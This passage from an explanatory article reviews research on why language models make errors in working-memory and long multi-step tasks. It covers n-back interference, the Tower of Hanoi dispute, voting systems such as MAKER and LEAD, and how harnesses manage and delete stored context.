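Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of these failures, though. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so a model's earlier mistakes couldn't affect its later answers. The median d′, which measures how well a model separates matches from non-matches and is 0 for guessing, fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Most false matches came from lures, which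 are letters that repeat one at a nearby but wrong distance. In the 2-back task, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of the lures that were one step off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Gong then looked inside the models for the step that failed. When a model missed a true match at 2-back, its most important attention heads attended elsewhere only 16% of the time, which suggests that most misses did not happen because attention was too blurred to pick out one letter among its neighbours. A simple classifier using the model's activations could also tell matches from lures almost perfectly, although the model's own answers barely separated them.

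Changing the models' activations gave further evidence that the models had found the right letter but that the other letters interfered with the decision. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters stood in the other positions raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model's d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than its 2-back score without the intervention. The method can identify the problem but not fix it, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the right one.

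Small two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on n-back did equally well at every n up to 6. The architecture can therefore do the task, and general language models do poorly at it because of what they learn.

### A number that nobody wrote down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, object that n-back doesn't measure a language model's working memory, because the model can look up the letters in the text. To test whether models can remember something that isn't in the text, they asked each of 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate runs, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model has settled on a number, the probabilities of "yes" over the ten questions should add up to 1.

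For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, because they answered "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, mainly because it answered "yes" to 7 about 60% of the time.

This partly follows from how transformers work. A transformer computes its activations from the text, and the text before the question was the same in every run, so any number it had picked without writing it down would also have been the same. A model with a private file could write a number down and look it up later.

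In another game, the model had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and reached 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of runs. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the model having no hidden object to consult. But when they told it the object at every step, it still got through all 250 questions without a contradiction in only 21% of runs, and adding the correct rankings of all the objects raised this to 27.5%. So the model usually failed at a long series of easy comparisons even when its context window contained everything it needed.

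### Values that keep changing

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep a running total, one of the simplest variables to keep up to date. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to the total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning in text, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, although the total after 15 turns takes at most 12 bits to store.

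If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a small improvement in an already accurate model lets it complete tasks about ten times as long.

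Accuracy per step also fell during a run. Part of the drop came from the length of the text, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the researchers corrected all the earlier answers. When they put wrong answers into the history instead, accuracy fell further, including in larger models. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned in text before answering. In a test of how many steps a reasoning model could carry out in a single reply, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, although the total needs only 19 bits even after 2,100 steps.

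Old information can also make newer information harder to retrieve, which psychologists call proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that each doubling of the interference lowers accuracy by about the same amount. The decline showed no sign of levelling off in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, and it didn't depend on the length of the input or the size of the context window. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, changing a variable from 7 to 9 overwrites the 7, so the old value can't interfere with the new one.

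Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that a version of this problem occurs in a computation where irrelevant tokens pile up at every step. The model's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t steps, so its chance of an error at each step rises toward that of guessing. If the model receives only the relevant text, the chance of an error stays constant. The theorem doesn't establish how large the advantage over guessing is at ordinary lengths, so it can't predict when a particular model will fail.

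### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon dropped to around zero. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. On the hardest puzzles, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined the Hanoi results, suggests that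 the models had implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models had stopped early with a remark about not making the answer too long. Some instances of the study's river-crossing puzzle had no solution, but models still received a score of zero for them. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

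Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible instances and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their main result. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because a model that runs out of room or stops early leaves the list unfinished rather than making a wrong move. On the programs, they replied that writing out the standard solution reveals little about reasoning, because it is probably in the training data.

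The dispute was mostly about reasoning, and the puzzle is an even worse test of memory. Each of ten disks is on one of three pegs, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible positions, and any one of them can be stored in 16 bits. The task needs even less, because the shortest solution passes through only 1,024 positions, which a ten-bit counter can track. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a prompt that explains how to find a move from its number. When the number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction.

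### Why small errors look like a collapse

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete a ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰²³ is about 0.36. The same accuracy gives very different results for other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Bits to store the position | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 8 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 13 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20 | 2% |
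| 20 | 1,048,575 | 32 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |

Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found that accuracy dropped suddenly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50 percentage points. They proposed that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is really reasoning algorithmically, and that a sudden collapse would point to pattern matching. But their own formula for success in the Tower of Hanoi is p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the formula gives a sudden collapse for any constant p below 1, even for a careful person who gets 0.1% of moves wrong.

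A constant error rate per move can't explain all the Tower of Hanoi results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. This test only rules out errors caused by random token selection, since the most likely token can itself be wrong.

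### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Their system, MAKER, made a separate call for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. This is close to Turing's description of a person who forgets everything after each step and relies on a note. At ten tokens a move, the full list of moves would take about 10.5 million tokens, far more than any of the context windows that Utsho and colleagues list, but no call had to process the full list.

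Short prompts alone would not have been enough, because a single wrong move would have ruined the run. For every move, MAKER therefore collected answers from repeated calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With p = 0.999, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the system completes all 1,048,575 moves 99.9% of the time. Keeping that success rate on longer tasks requires the lead to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

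The formula assumes that errors on the same move are independent. In a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen positions, two runs never both got the same position wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted replies also tended to contain mistakes. MAKER discarded both kinds and generated new ones, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

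MAKER was given the rule for solving the puzzle. Its success shows that the model could apply that rule reliably when software stored the position and checked each answer by voting, without any increase in the model's own memory.

### Moves that go wrong every time

Voting fails when a model consistently prefers the wrong answer, because more votes only make the wrong majority more certain. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With n = 13, the puzzle takes 195 moves and a position takes 29 bits to store, so it is far shorter than the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi and needs slightly less memory. It is still harder for the models. Their mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi were rare and evenly spread across moves, but in Checkers Jumping they got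 most moves right and a few particular moves wrong more than half the time.

The researchers gave the models the solution strategy and compared several ways of dividing the work. In one, the model wrote as many moves as it could, and a new call continued from the resulting position, much as coding tools compact a long history into a summary. In another, each call made only one move, as in MAKER. One move per call generally worked better, which suggests that isolating the steps mattered more than keeping the text short. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where it could get through some hard moves if it had already made a few correct ones in the same reply.

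Their own method, LEAD, uses that effect. If several single-move answers agree, it accepts them. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system takes a vote on what these predictions imply for the disputed move. The percentage of runs that solved the puzzle rose considerably:

| Model and puzzle size | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
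|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The position alone determines the next move, so the model doesn't strictly need the extra text. The text helps because working through the following moves can expose a mistake. Discarding as much text as possible is therefore not always best. Different models also struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the shared errors.

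### Choosing what to keep

In deployed systems, the program around the model makes many of these choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. It builds the prompts, calls outside tools and manages the stored state, so it includes the context manager.

The puzzles have tiny states, but a long project or months of conversation may not fit into any context window. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives other reasons why longer windows aren't a complete solution. Models often miss information in the middle of a long text, and a standard transformer's computing time and memory grow with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples both.

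MemGPT, a system from 2023, gives the model the latest exchanges, a running summary of older ones, and a searchable external store of past messages. A harness can also split the work among separate calls, each with its own short context, as MAKER did for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Running code reduces the load on the model's memory further. When a computer runs the 15-disk program that Lawsen asked for, it keeps track of all 32,767 moves, and the model only has to write a correct program.

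Stored information also has to be kept up to date, and Ohrimenko shows that removing even a single fact can be hard. In one example, the user mentions living in Paris, and the model sees only the last five messages at each turn. By the eighth message, the original statement has left the window, but a reply still reveals where the user lives because an earlier reply had repeated it. When a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to remove a fact from its list of saved memories, it did so, but then referred to the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

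A fact in these systems may have copies in the history, in summaries and in later replies, so it can't be erased by overwriting one place, as a symbol on a Turing machine's tape can. Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which messages the model was given when it wrote each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies. DeLLM gives the model only the messages most relevant to each question, because if the model were always given the whole history, deleting an early message would remove almost everything after it.
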